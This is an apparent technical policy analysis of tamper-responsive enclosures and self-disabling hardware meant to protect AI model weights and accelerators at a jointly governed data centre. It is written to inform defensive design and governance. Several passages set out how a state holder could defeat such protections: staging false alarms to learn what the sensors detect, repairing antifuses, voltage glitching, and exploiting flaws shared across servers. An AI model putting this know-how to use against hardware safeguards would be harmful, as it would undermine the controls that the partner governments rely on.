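If unplugging the server disabled the sensors, the holder could then open the casing without triggering a response. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose a battery, inside or outside the enclosure, to keep the sensors running.

A battery eventually runs out, so the device has to erase its key while it still has the energy. Otherwise the holder could simply wait for the battery to die before trying to extract the key. A common solution is to keep the key in memory that loses its contents without power. If the battery dies or somebody cuts its wires, the key disappears on its own. Such memory can retain data for longer after losing power when it is very cold, which is one reason devices also treat extreme cold as an attack.

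The partners have to choose how long the battery lasts. If the sensors and memory use one milliwatt, a 10-watt-hour battery would last 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. A holder could study an unplugged server throughout that time with the key still inside it. A three-day battery would leave the holder much less time, but a four-day power cut would then erase the keys in all 1,250 servers at the example site. The device cannot distinguish a seizure from a failed substation, so it has to treat both as tampering. The drone strikes of March 2026, which cut power to data centres in the Gulf, show that an honest host could suffer a long blackout.

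### Why erasing a short key is enough

The *Pueblo*'s crew had to destroy each document separately. An encrypted store is much easier to destroy, because erasing the key makes all of it unreadable. The EP-3's cipher machines used keys of 128 *bits* (ones and zeros), which fit in 16 bytes. A modern device might use 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Overwriting 32 bytes takes a tiny fraction of a second and very little energy, while overwriting the 1-terabyte weights file would take over two minutes on a fast drive that writes 7 GB a second.

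A holder with the encrypted file could try to guess the key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the time.

Devices often arrange keys in layers, with a *key-encryption key* that unlocks the other keys. Erasing the top key makes everything beneath it unreadable, but only if no other copy exists within the holder's reach. At the example site, the five parties could keep their shares of the key elsewhere. If a server erased its copy by mistake, any three parties could combine their shares and load the key again.

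Erasing a key does not affect the readable weights in the accelerators' memory while a server is answering queries.

### Enclosures that generate their own key

Some devices calculate their key from irregularities in their own casing instead of storing it. In capacitive designs, small variations in the mesh's tracks give each mesh its own pattern of capacitances, from which the device calculates a key-encryption key when it starts. A physical feature used as a fingerprint in this way is called a *physical unclonable function* (PUF).

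The advantage is that the enclosure needs no power while the server is switched off. The holder gains nothing by leaving the server unplugged for a year, and the partners can ship it without the risk that a flat battery will erase its keys. After a power cut, an intact server can recalculate its key.

Capacitances also change with temperature and age, so the device has to tolerate small differences. It does this with an error-correcting code, which recovers the original data from a slightly damaged copy. Suppose a mesh gives 128 readings and ordinary temperature changes make up to ten of them wrong. The code then has to correct ten errors. But if a small hole disturbs only six readings, the code will correct those too, and the device will calculate the right key despite the intrusion. If the designer allows only five corrections, the hole will destroy the key, but so can ordinary temperature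 changes.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this trade-off a "dilemma" and proposes a coding method to address it. The method draws on the theory of secret communication, in which a code can let the intended receiver recover a message while an eavesdropper with a noisier signal cannot. Here the intact device is the receiver, and tampering adds the noise. Researchers are still studying how much protection this approach can provide, as in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025).

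A PUF cannot protect a running server by itself. Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating the key might take seconds, compared with roughly a millisecond for active sensing. Once generated, the key is also present in the device's circuits, where an attacker with laboratory equipment might be able to read it. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing those circuits where nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh. An accelerator site would probably need both active sensors while the server is running and a PUF while it is off. The server would then lose its working copy of the key in a power cut but could restore it afterwards if the enclosure was intact. This would largely solve the problem of choosing a battery life.

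### Research prototypes

Several teams have built enclosures or sensors of these types. In 2018, Immler and colleagues described B-TREPID, a battery-free envelope that wraps around a circuit board, and in 2019 they described covers that fit over the components on a board. Electronics beneath the mesh check its tracks for breaks and short circuits, measure its capacitances and derive a key from them. Obermaier and Immler's review, *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, traces the field from battery-backed monitoring to enclosures like these.

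In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat and colleagues used radio sensing to protect a whole computer inside its metal case. This could suit AI hardware, because the antennas don't have to cover every surface and the case can stay largely as it is. However, Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that detection tests of the prototype had used only metal probes. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, so those tests don't show how well the system would detect a plastic or ceramic tool.

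Götte and Scheuermann built an *inertial* security module, in which the mesh spins around the protected computer at high speed. A tool would have to pass through a moving barrier, so the mesh can be much coarser than a stationary one. A motion sensor on the spinning part raises the alarm if anything slows it down. A coarse mesh can have gaps for airflow, which helps cool hot equipment. But a data centre would need to keep thousands of rotors turning for years, and every motor failure would set off an alarm.

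None of these prototypes was designed for a data-centre accelerator running at full power. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a proof of concept for their own rule-checking system was under way. It used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements.

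### Why accelerators are harder to enclose

An AI server is much larger and hotter than the cryptographic modules that existing enclosures protect. The table compares a hypothetical module on a plug-in card with a server at the example site. The module's figures and the server's dimensions are assumptions.

| | Cryptographic module | Server with eight accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 17 × 11 × 2 cm | 90 × 45 × 36 cm |
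| Surface to protect | 0.05 square metres | 1.8 square metres |
| Heat to remove | 20 watts | 9,600 watts from the accelerators alone |
| Connections through the wall | One cable | Power, networking and coolant |
| If a part fails | Replace the whole module | Open the server and repair it |

#### Heat

Heat causes the biggest problem. The temperature difference needed to push heat through a layer of material is:

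temperature difference = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

Suppose a designer puts 2 cm of solid copper between a chip and its cooling system to leave room for a protective barrier. Copper has a conductivity of about 400 watts per metre per degree. Nvidia's H100 gives off up to 700 watts through about 8 square centimetres of silicon, so the copper would raise the chip's temperature by about 43°C. The newer B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts through about twice the area, so the increase would be about 38°C. If the coolant arrives at 40°C and the chip has to stay below 85°C, the copper alone would use up most of the 45°C available. The true increase would be lower because heat also spreads sideways through the copper, but there would still be little left for the rest of the cooling system.

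A mesh printed on ordinary plastic film would be far worse. Plastic conducts heat about 2,000 times less well than copper, so even a film 0.1 mm thick would need a temperature difference of 375°C across it to carry the B200's heat. The same film would add only about 2°C to the 20-watt module if the heat spread over 50 square centimetres. A ceramic film that conducted heat 100 times better than plastic would add about 4°C to the B200, which is tolerable, but someone would have to make a mesh on it that stayed reliable through years of heating and cooling.

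The alternative is to put the cooling plates inside the enclosure and let air or liquid carry the heat through the wall. Removing 9,600 watts with air that warms by 15°C takes about half a cubic metre of air every second. At 3 metres a second, that air would need an opening of 0.18 square metres, larger than the whole front of the server. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. The foam would slow the air down, so the fans would have to work harder.

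Liquid cooling makes the enclosure much easier to protect. Water that warms by 10°C could remove the same heat at about 14 litres a minute, which would fit through two pipes 2 cm wide. The designer would then have to protect two small openings instead of most of a wall.

#### Cables

An H100 can exchange 900 GB a second with neighbouring accelerators, which takes 72 pairs of wires if each pair carries 100 gigabits a second. Every cable that passes through the enclosure wall needs a gap in the mesh, and bending or lengthening the cables to hide the gap could weaken these fast signals. Sealing eight accelerators in one enclosure keeps most of this traffic inside it.

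Network connections of up to 800 gigabits a second each still have to leave the enclosure. So do the power cables, which at 50 volts would carry about 190 amperes for the accelerators alone. A small module can bring out a thin ribbon cable between overlapping folds of mesh, but thick copper power cables are harder to bring out this way.

#### Repairs

Sensors cannot distinguish a repair from an attack, so the partners would have to erase a server's keys before opening it. After the repair, they would have to reseal it, test the sensors and reload the keys. If the enclosure generated its own key, opening it might also destroy the mesh.

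At the failure rate assumed earlier, about 420 servers a year would need a repair. If each repair required a new $5,000 enclosure, replacements would cost $2.1 million a year, on top of $6.25 million for the original set. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept cost increases of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulators, and 20% with high-level support. For accelerators priced at $400 million, these limits would be $4–8 million, $20 million and $80 million. The original enclosures would fit within the lowest limit, but three years of replacements would push the total above it.

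### False alarms

Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare. If 0.1% of servers have one in a given year, the example site would lose the keys of about one server a year. At 2%, it would lose the keys of about 25 servers a year, or one every two weeks.

The higher rate may be more realistic for a first design. The server in the table has about 36 times the surface area of the module. If mesh faults increase in proportion to area, a design that gives one false alarm per 2,000 modules each year would have an annual false-alarm rate of about 1.8% at server size. Larger temperature changes and repeated handling would probably increase the rate further.

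A device also has to avoid false alarms over a very large number of readings. At one reading per millisecond, a server takes over 31 billion a year. To keep its chance of a false alarm at 0.1% a year, the chance of error in each reading has to be about 3 in 100 trillion. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several abnormal readings in a row. If random noise affects one reading in a million, and the errors are independent, three consecutive errors would occur about once in 30 million years. Requiring three would delay the response by only two milliseconds. It would not prevent false alarms from a cracked track or a leaking pipe, because the abnormal readings would continue.

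As long as the device erases only its keys, an isolated false alarm costs little. Taking the server out of service for two days while inspectors examine it and the partners reload the key would cost about $450 to $650, with the accelerators' price spread over their useful life. If the device also disabled its chips, each false alarm would cost $320,000 in accelerators, and 25 a year would cost $8 million.

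The interruptions would matter more during training, because losing one server can stop a job that runs on all of them. But ordinary hardware faults are much more common than false alarms. At the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, a job using all 10,000 accelerators would stop nearly 2,000 times a year, so 25 false alarms would add only about 1% to that total.

A single fault that affects many servers would be more serious. If a cooling failure heated the whole hall, all 1,250 servers might erase their keys within minutes. The partners would then have to check every casing before reloading anything, which would take eight inspectors about a week at the speed assumed earlier. A week of idle accelerators would cost between $2 million and $3 million. If designers let the temperature sensors be switched off during a known cooling fault, a holder could deliberately cause such a fault to disable them.

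A covert holder could also set off alarms deliberately to learn which intrusions the sensors detect, then blame accidents, as it could with broken seals. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, four or more alarms would occur by chance in only about 4% of years, so the holder could run perhaps two such tests a year without standing out. At 2%, the partners would have equal reason for suspicion only after about 35 alarms in a year, so the holder could hide around ten tests among the 25 genuine accidents.

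## What an AI accelerator could destroy when it is seized

When a sealed server at the example site detects an intrusion, it can destroy its identity key, the keys that decrypt the model weights, the weights in its working memory, the firmware and calibration data its accelerators need, and the accelerators' circuits. Erasing the keys and the working memory keeps whoever holds the server from getting the model, while destroying the firmware or the circuits also keeps them from using the accelerators for computing.

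| What the server destroys | What the holder loses | What the holder keeps | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key | The ability to pass the server off as intact | Accelerators that still calculate | A new key, which the partners register after an inspection |
| Keys that decrypt the weights | The use of the encrypted file on the server's disks | The encrypted file, and any weights already readable in memory | A spare key, or three of the five parties' shares |
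| Weights in working memory | The readable copy in that server | Copies in other servers or elsewhere | The encrypted file and its key |
| Firmware and calibration data | Accelerators that start and run correctly | Undamaged chips | One leaked copy of the firmware, and new calibration |
| Circuits | The accelerators | The building, its power supply and any spare chips | New accelerators |

### The identity key

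Each server signs reports about its software with a private key that no other device has. In the flexHEG design, the tamper response wipes this key along with the device's other secrets, as Petrie and colleagues explained in 2025. Without the key, the holder cannot pass off an opened server as intact, because the partners' software would reject the server's reports and nobody would send it shares of a decryption key.

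Erasing the key does not slow the accelerators, so it mainly hurts a holder who is hiding the seizure. A holder who seized them openly has already lost its partners' trust and can run software that does not check the key. The manufacturer could change this by pairing each accelerator with one rule-checking processor. If the accelerator could not run without that processor, erasing the processor's key would stop the accelerator too. Petrie and colleagues raised the idea of pairing in 2024 because someone could intercept accelerators before the manufacturer added the processor.

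The partners can easily replace the key by inspecting the server and registering a new one. The holder can generate a key in a fraction of a second, but it would not be on the partners' list. If the tamper response failed in even one server, a covert holder might extract a genuine key and forge reports until the partners removed that key from their list.

### The keys that decrypt the weights

Erasing keys is the most mature tamper response. The cryptographic cards in IBM's mainframes wipe their keys when they detect probes or manipulation of power, radiation or temperature, according to IBM's *A Synopsis of z Systems Crypto Hardware*. An AI server could likewise erase the key that decrypts the model weights on its disks.

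Storage specialists call this method *cryptographic erase*. NIST, the US standards body, revised its advice on it in September 2025, partly to clarify when someone outside the device may manage the keys (NIST, 2025). According to BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, the method may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up the keys, deposited them with a third party or stored them outside the device, and it does not protect unencrypted data.

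Both limits matter at the example site. Operators normally want backups, because a device can erase its keys by mistake. Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions*, a manual page for the company's key-storage modules, lists restoring from a backup as the way to recover from some erasures. A host government would look for that backup first. If an administrator had left a spare key in a safe on site, erasing the keys in all 1,250 servers would delay the government only until it opened the safe.

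Splitting the backup among the five parties largely solves this. Suppose each party has a 2% chance of losing its share in a given year, independently of the others. The key becomes unrecoverable only if at least three shares are lost, and the chance of that is about 1 in 13,000. The host already has one of the three shares it needs to recover the key. If it has a 5% chance of stealing or extorting each partner's share, it has about a 1.4% chance of getting at least two. This risk is separate from the risk that a server fails to erase its copy, so improving the servers would not reduce it. Keeping a partner's share at an embassy in the host country would increase it.

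The servers also hold copies of each other's secrets. If all 1,250 shared one key, erasing it from one server would achieve nothing while the others still had it. Giving each server its own key prevents a key taken from one from unlocking another's disks. But each server's disks contain the whole model, so the holder needs to defeat only one server.

### The weights in working memory

While a server is answering queries, its accelerators' memory holds the model's weights in readable form. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable governments, calls for tamper protection around the accelerators' memory and computing cores.

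The server could overwrite the accelerators' memory. Petrie and Aarne put the memory speed of an Nvidia H100 at about 3 TB a second. At that speed, an accelerator could overwrite its 192 GB in about 64 milliseconds, and all eight could do so at once. A drill moving at 1 cm a second would advance less than a millimetre in that time. But the accelerators must keep working during the overwrite, and the holder might cut the power just before breaking in, so the server would need its own stored energy. Running all eight accelerators at full power for 64 milliseconds would take about 600 joules. A 10-watt-hour battery stores nearly 60 times as much, but a small battery could not deliver the 9,600 watts required. The server would need large capacitors or a battery with a higher power output.

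Cutting the power also clears this type of memory, usually within seconds at normal operating temperatures, though more slowly in the cold.

Alternatively, the accelerator could encrypt everything it sent to its memory, so that erasing one short key would make the memory unreadable. Petrie and colleagues estimated in 2024 that encrypting 900 GB a second would take around 3% of an H100's computing power. At that rate, encrypting 3 TB a second would take roughly 10%. Only the small fraction of the weights passing through the computing cores at any instant would then be readable. The loss of computing power would be hard to justify at an ordinary data centre but might be acceptable at a jointly controlled one.

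The partners lose little whichever method the designers choose, because they can reload the weights from an encrypted copy. The holder would have to find another copy or train a comparable model.

### Firmware and calibration data

An accelerator needs firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages it, and may also depend on tuned settings. If both were encrypted and the server erased the key, the chips would be undamaged but unable to start. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2025 that export rules could require tamper response, such as "bricking" a chip by wiping data it needs to start, in case an untrusted government seized chips.

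The weakness of erasing firmware is that every accelerator of the same type can use the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the firmware or the tuning procedure only once to unlock all its devices, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Many accelerators run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but a leaked copy of the official version is already signed.

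If 200 employees have access and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the firmware in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% a year, or 45% over three years. Limiting access to 20 people would reduce the three-year figure to about 6%. The holder might also get the firmware from an accelerator of the same type that it bought legally. Calibration settings that differed from chip to chip would slow the holder down, but it could work out each chip's settings once it had the tuning procedure.

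Erasing firmware therefore delays a holder that has not prepared. It is a poor way to deny computing power permanently, though the partners can reverse it after a false alarm.

### Disabling the chip

The response has to damage the accelerator itself to deny the holder computing power permanently. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo that called for funding and research teams, set the goal that nobody could bypass the rule-checking hardware without permanently disabling the device. The flexHEG reports describe three methods for disabling the accelerator.

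#### One-time-programmable bits

Chips can contain memory bits that can be set only once, such as *antifuses*. An antifuse starts as a gap between two conductors, and a high voltage permanently connects them. Designers would spread thousands or millions of these bits through the accelerator and alter components such as its multiplication circuits to stop working once the bits were set. If a sensor detected tampering or the power failed, nearby capacitors would supply the energy to set the bits.

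Petrie and colleagues thought this approach could probably be manufactured in 2024, although engineers would still have to design the circuits. They noted that an attacker could not reset an antifuse by depositing electrons on it, though this might work on other types of memory. They suggested burying the antifuses far from the chip's surface, but left open whether an automated focused ion beam machine could repair them quickly.

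The repair time would depend heavily on the number of bits in each accelerator. If each repair took one second and the holder had 30 machines, repairing 10,000 accelerators would take about 39 days with 10,000 bits in each, and more than ten years with a million. A holder might repair only part of each chip, so the bits would have to disable every valuable part many times over.

Whoever holds a seized accelerator may be able to reverse a setting that switches off working circuits, but repairing broken circuits is much harder. A researcher used a voltage glitch to re-enable parts of an Nvidia mining card that had been disabled at the factory but were still intact.

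These bits have to be designed into the chip, so nobody can add them to existing accelerators. This is also a commercial problem. Baker and colleagues warn that tightening the security of features on an AI chip might mean delaying or replacing the whole chip.

#### Capacitor discharge

Large capacitors outside the chip would charge during normal operation. On a tamper signal, they would discharge into critical parts of the accelerator at a voltage high enough to destroy them. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting, because it needs only fairly simple added circuits and no change to the main chip.

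They report no tests on accelerators. The surge might destroy circuits near the connections where it enters but spare those deeper in the chip, so engineers would have to check what still worked afterwards. Technicians would also have to work near equipment that stores a dangerous charge. A circuit outside the chip is probably easier to disconnect than one inside it, so this method relies more on the casing than one built into the chip would.

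#### Reactive material

Nanothermite is a reactive material that releases intense heat very quickly. The manufacturer would put it on the chip's surface during packaging, when it mounts the chip in its housing. A small electrical pulse would ignite the nanothermite. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which a capacitor inside the enclosure supplies the energy.

This leaves the chip's design unchanged, so manufacturers could add it late in development. Petrie and colleagues also liked that it would make clear that the chip no longer worked and might make the design harder to reverse-engineer. But they warned that it could complicate manufacturing and be unsafe if badly designed. Fitting it to installed accelerators would require repackaging them or working on each chip's surface, and it could start a fire in a hall containing 10,000 of them.

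The memo suggests a fail-safe in which a powered circuit prevents ignition, so that losing power destroys the chip. This would keep a holder from defeating the mechanism by waiting for the battery to run out. But a blackout that outlasted the battery could destroy all $400 million of the site's accelerators. Delivery would also be risky, so the memo proposes supplying power during shipment, as with refrigerated goods.

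| Method | Can it go on existing accelerators? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One-time-programmable bits | No, it needs a new chip design | Years of lead time, and uncertainty about repair |
| Capacitor discharge | Probably | The damage may be incomplete, and the circuit is easier to reach |
| Reactive material | Only new ones in practice, though the chip design can stay the same | Fire, and harder manufacturing |

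None of the three is ready. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how to add self-destruct mechanisms to tamper protection as an open research question. In April 2026 Ansari placed hardware off-switches, including fuses that blow on intrusion, in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He gave a lower rating, "speculative", to requiring several parties' cryptographic approval for a training run.

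Whichever method designers use, the server should erase its keys, then clear the accelerators' memory, and only then disable the accelerators. An accelerator whose circuits have burned out cannot overwrite its memory, which is in separate chips beside the processor and might survive.

#### Stopping the chip without damaging it

Some proposals avoid destroying the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes the design with thousands of small licence-checking blocks. According to Ansari, each block has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip operates, and the chip stops working if nobody renews it. The partners can reverse a mistake by issuing a new licence, so a false alarm costs far less than ruining $320,000 of accelerators. But the holder still has intact chips and can keep looking for a way to unlock them. The design is also meant for the next generation of accelerators,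 so it would not help with those already installed.

### How reliable the response has to be

Suppose the holder opens all 1,250 servers, the response in each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, and each failure gives the holder the weights and eight working accelerators. The holder then has about a 71% chance of getting the weights, as in the earlier calculation for a one-in-1,000 chance per server, but gets only about ten usable accelerators on average. The mechanism therefore denies the holder almost all the computing power but protects the weights poorly.

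To cut the chance of losing the weights to 1%, the failure rate *f* must satisfy:

1 − (1 − *f*)^1250 = 0.01

This gives a failure rate of about 1 in 124,000, which is 124 times lower than 0.1%.

#### What a failed attempt costs the holder

The holder cannot tell in advance which tamper response will fail, so it has to keep breaking into servers until one does. If the response only erases secrets, each failed attempt costs the holder $20,000, the figure assumed earlier for opening a server. With weights worth $500 million, continuing is worthwhile if at least one response in 25,000 fails. If the response also destroys the accelerators, each failed attempt costs about $340,000, and at least one response in about 1,500 must fail. Destroying the accelerators therefore also helps protect the weights, because it makes repeated attempts more expensive.

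This deters only a holder that cares about losing accelerators. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,500, a government willing to sacrifice every accelerator on the site would still have about a 57% chance of getting the weights.

#### Flaws that all servers share

Assuming that the servers fail independently is optimistic, because they would probably have the same sensors, erasing software and casing. A holder that found a flaw in one could use it on all 1,250. A bad batch of batteries could also make many servers fail together. The table adds a 5% chance that the holder finds a flaw common to every server.

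| Independent failure rate | Chance of losing the weights, no shared flaw | Chance with a 5% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% | 16% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 5% |

Beyond a certain point, making each server more reliable barely reduces the risk, because nearly all of what remains comes from the shared flaw. The flaw also means that the holder gets almost no accelerators in 19 cases out of 20 and all 10,000 in the other.

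The 5% is a guess and could be far too low. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module it had obtained. This seems to conflict with Petrie and Aarne's finding that nobody had publicly broken any of the four devices then certified at level 4. The expert may have been thinking of weaker modules, but a holder with time and 1,250 specimens is in a better position than most researchers.

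#### Where to put a second design

Using more than one design could make it less likely that the holder unlocks every accelerator, but more likely that the weights are lost. If the site divided its servers equally among five designs, each with an independent 5% chance of a flaw, all five would be very unlikely to have one. But the chance that at least one design had a flaw would rise to about 23%, and one flawed design is enough to lose the weights.

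Two different erasing systems in every server would be better, because the holder would have to defeat both. If each had an independent 5% chance of a flaw, both would be flawed only 0.25% of the time. If each also failed at random in one server in 1,000, both would fail in one server in a million. The gain shrinks quickly if the systems share anything, such as a power source. If one in ten of the random failures affected both systems, the chance of losing the weights from these failures alone would be about 12%.

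### What no chip can destroy

Even a perfect tamper response leaves the holder with the example site's building, cooling system and at least 12 megawatts of power. If these cost $10 million per megawatt to build, that infrastructure is worth at least $120 million. The holder can fill the site with other accelerators if it can buy them.

The holder may already have accelerators outside the sealed casings. At the assumed 5% annual failure rate, a three-month stock of spares would be 125 accelerators. If these were kept unsealed in a storeroom, the holder could assemble 15 servers without triggering any sensors. One server is enough to run the model, so the partners would have to keep the spares abroad or seal them before delivery. The partners would have no control over accelerators that the host had bought for its own data centres.

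The staff also know how to run the site and the model. Thiergart and colleagues treat AI research and software as critical assets because they could help an adversary develop comparable systems. They also include a model's inputs and outputs, since someone could use the outputs to *distil* the model, which means training another model to imitate it. The host of the example site is a legitimate user and may have saved years of outputs. Distillation would probably produce a weaker model, but no tamper response could prevent distillation.

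Copies of the weights held elsewhere also survive. Developers may have given a version to a testing team, stored an earlier one at another data centre, or made a compressed one for smaller machines. If the host can reach and read any of these, it has an easier way to get the weights than breaking into the sealed servers. Thiergart and colleagues recommend keeping systems with direct access to weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single facility, and using encrypted physical media for large transfers between them. Splitting the weights between sites would go further, because no single site would have a full copy.

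The partners benefit from some of the same limits, because their encrypted copy abroad would survive even if every server at the site were destroyed.

### Running a finished model and training a new one

At a site that runs a finished model, the weights are the most valuable thing to seize. Every server has a complete copy, so if the tamper response fails on just one server, the holder can get all the weights. If the response still disables the accelerators in the other servers, the holder can run perhaps one copy of the model, compared with the 1,250 the site ran.

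How much that limits the holder depends on what it wants the model for. One copy could be enough to study the model, remove its safeguards or answer a few officials' questions. A government that wanted thousands of copies working on research would need far more hardware. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of models that can automate AI research to come increasingly from research inside the developer's organisation, more than from serving customers. As that happens, disabling the chips would become a more important protection, even at a site that does no training.

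At a training site, the model is unfinished and the computing power matters more. Training DeepSeek V3 took about 115,000 accelerator-days. A run of that size would take more than 30 years on the ten accelerators that survive on average in the reliability example. A holder that seized the site halfway through such a run and obtained the partly trained weights would still need about 57,000 accelerator-days to finish.

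Training also changes where the weights are. If one copy of the model were spread across 256 servers and the tamper response failed in one, the holder would get less than 0.5% of the weights. But training runs are often interrupted, so developers regularly save the model's state in files called *checkpoints*. These usually go to separate storage machines, which might be outside the sealed casings, so the accelerators' enclosures would have to encrypt each checkpoint before it left and erase the key on intrusion. If the storage machines had the key, the holder could read the latest checkpoint without opening a sealed server.

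| What the response destroys | Holder of a site that runs a finished model | Holder of a site that trains new models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Matters mainly to a covert holder | Matters mainly to a covert holder |
| Decryption keys and readable weights | Loses the main prize | Loses the current run, but can start another if the chips work |
| Firmware and calibration data | Needs one working server, so it may lose little | Loses the use of the site until it obtains a copy |
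| Circuits | Can run few copies of the model | Loses the main prize |

Key erasure and memory clearing are therefore the priority at a site that runs finished models, and partners could add them without waiting for a new generation of accelerators. A training site needs chip-disabling methods more, but the most deeply integrated of these are years away. Many sites do both kinds of work, so the holder can take the models or the chips, whichever are less well protected. Even at a training site, a finished model on disk would be as valuable as one at a site built to run it.

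## Whether the parties would trust hardware that disables itself

If engineers could build any of these mechanisms into the example site's servers, the five governments would still have to decide whether to rely on it. A tamper response is *credible* if it will work when the holder breaks in, the holder cannot switch it off beforehand, and every party believes both.

A tamper response does not deter a host that doubts it will work. If the response fails one time in a million but the host thinks it fails one time in a hundred, the host may still seize the site. The partners would then lose their servers, and the host would be left with ruined chips. Partners who doubt the response would refuse to put the weights at the site. The host also needs to believe that the servers will not destroy themselves when nobody has tampered with them.

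### How many servers the parties would have to destroy

The most direct test is to break into complete servers and see whether each one responds. If the response fails with probability *f*, the chance that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*f*. So if *n* tests produce no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

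Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would therefore require testing about 3,000 servers, and the example site has only 1,250. If the response burns out the accelerators, each test also costs $320,000. The last column of the table gives the host's chance of getting the weights by opening every server, assuming the true failure rate is the highest the tests allow.

| Servers tested with no failures | Highest failure rate the tests allow | Price of the accelerators | Host's chance of getting the weights |
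|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | $16 million | over 99.99% |
| 300 | 1% | $96 million | over 99.99% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | $400 million | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $960 million | 71% |
| 372,000 | 1 in 124,000 | $119 billion | 1% |

A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 4,700 servers to bring it down to 0.1%. If the engineers then fixed the fault, the new design would have no test record.

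These figures also apply only to the attacks the testers tried. Three thousand successful tests against drills would be good evidence that the batteries and sensors are reliable, but weak evidence about a tool the testers never used. A holder can choose its method of attack, and would choose one the testers had missed.

Engineers could avoid most of the cost by testing parts separately. Erasing keys destroys no hardware, so they could trigger the erasure thousands of times in one server and reload the keys each time. To test the casing, they could replace the accelerators with electric heaters that give off the same 9,600 watts. At the $5,000 per enclosure assumed earlier, 3,000 destructive tests would cost $15 million. For tests of the disabling mechanism, the manufacturer could supply chips that had failed its quality checks.

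Suppose the response works only if the sensors, controller, stored energy and damage mechanism all work. If tests put an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate of each part, the whole response could still fail up to 0.4% of the time. Lowering the limit for the whole response to 0.1% would take about 12,000 tests of each part, and the testers would be less than 95% sure that all four limits held.

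O'Gara and colleagues warn that securing each component in isolation is not enough, because the connections between an accelerator and the rest of the system, and between the processor and memory chips inside the accelerator, also pose risks. They suggest several protections that check and trigger one another. Engineers would have to test these protections together, since connected protections can also spread a false alarm.

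### Open designs, secret designs and random samples

Even a perfect test record would not show that the manufacturer built the installed servers the same way as the tested ones. A government that helped design the hardware might also have planted a weakness. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure vulnerable to one specific type of laser attack, and say such flaws may be very difficult to rule out.

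Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design of the rule-checking processor, so that anyone can analyse it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure might make physical irregularities easier to spot, and the parties could load different configurations that do the same job, which would make many hidden circuits impractical. They also want experts from the other side to review each design decision and investigate any that looks suspicious. Inspectors would take some components apart to check that they match the documents.

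Random sampling makes it risky for a manufacturer to weaken many units. Suppose the partners order 2,500 enclosures, choose 1,250 at random to take apart, and install the rest. The extra enclosures would cost $6.25 million. If ten of the 2,500 were sabotaged, the chance that all ten escaped inspection would be about 0.1%. A single sabotaged enclosure would have a 50% chance of reaching the site, and one is enough to lose the weights if the host knows which it is. These figures also assume that inspectors would recognise sabotage in the units they take apart.

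Publishing the design conflicts with the secrecy usual in hardware security. Cryptographers can publish their algorithms because the security depends on a key, which the owner can change. An enclosure's security depends partly on where its sensors are and what they can miss, and a published design would help an attacker work out both. Sharing the design only among the parties would not solve this, because the host is one of them and could be the attacker.

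One compromise would be to publish the design but vary each unit. A machine could choose the route of each mesh and the position of each sensor at random while all the parties watched, and keep no record of its choices. The host would know how the enclosures worked in general, but not the layout of any particular server. Auditors would find random layouts harder to check, because there would be no single drawing to compare them with. The strongest enclosures now on sale have secret designs, so there is little evidence of how well a published design would resist a government.

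### Who can fire the response, and who can disarm it

A *self-contained* trigger reacts only to the server's own sensors, while a *remote* trigger also fires when someone outside sends a command. Partners might want a remote trigger so they could act when soldiers surrounded the building, before anyone touched a casing. But a prepared holder would cut the network cables first, and the command would never arrive. If the servers destroyed themselves whenever the connection failed, a damaged cable could ruin $400 million of accelerators.

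A remote trigger therefore works badly against the holder it is meant for, and it exposes an honest host to the risk of misuse. Requiring several signatures would reduce that risk. Suppose each of the four partners has a 2% chance a year of losing control of its signing key. If any one key could fire the trigger, the annual chance that someone could misuse it would be about 8%. If firing it took three of the four keys, the chance would be about 1 in 32,000. Neither figure includes the risk that a software flaw lets an attacker skip the signature check, or that three partners decide together to cripple the host.

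In the flexHEG design, Petrie and colleagues specify that tamper detection and response should be fully self-contained and separate from the rule-checking processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. The processor can still block the accelerator if the parties withhold an update, but the block does no damage and the parties can reverse it.

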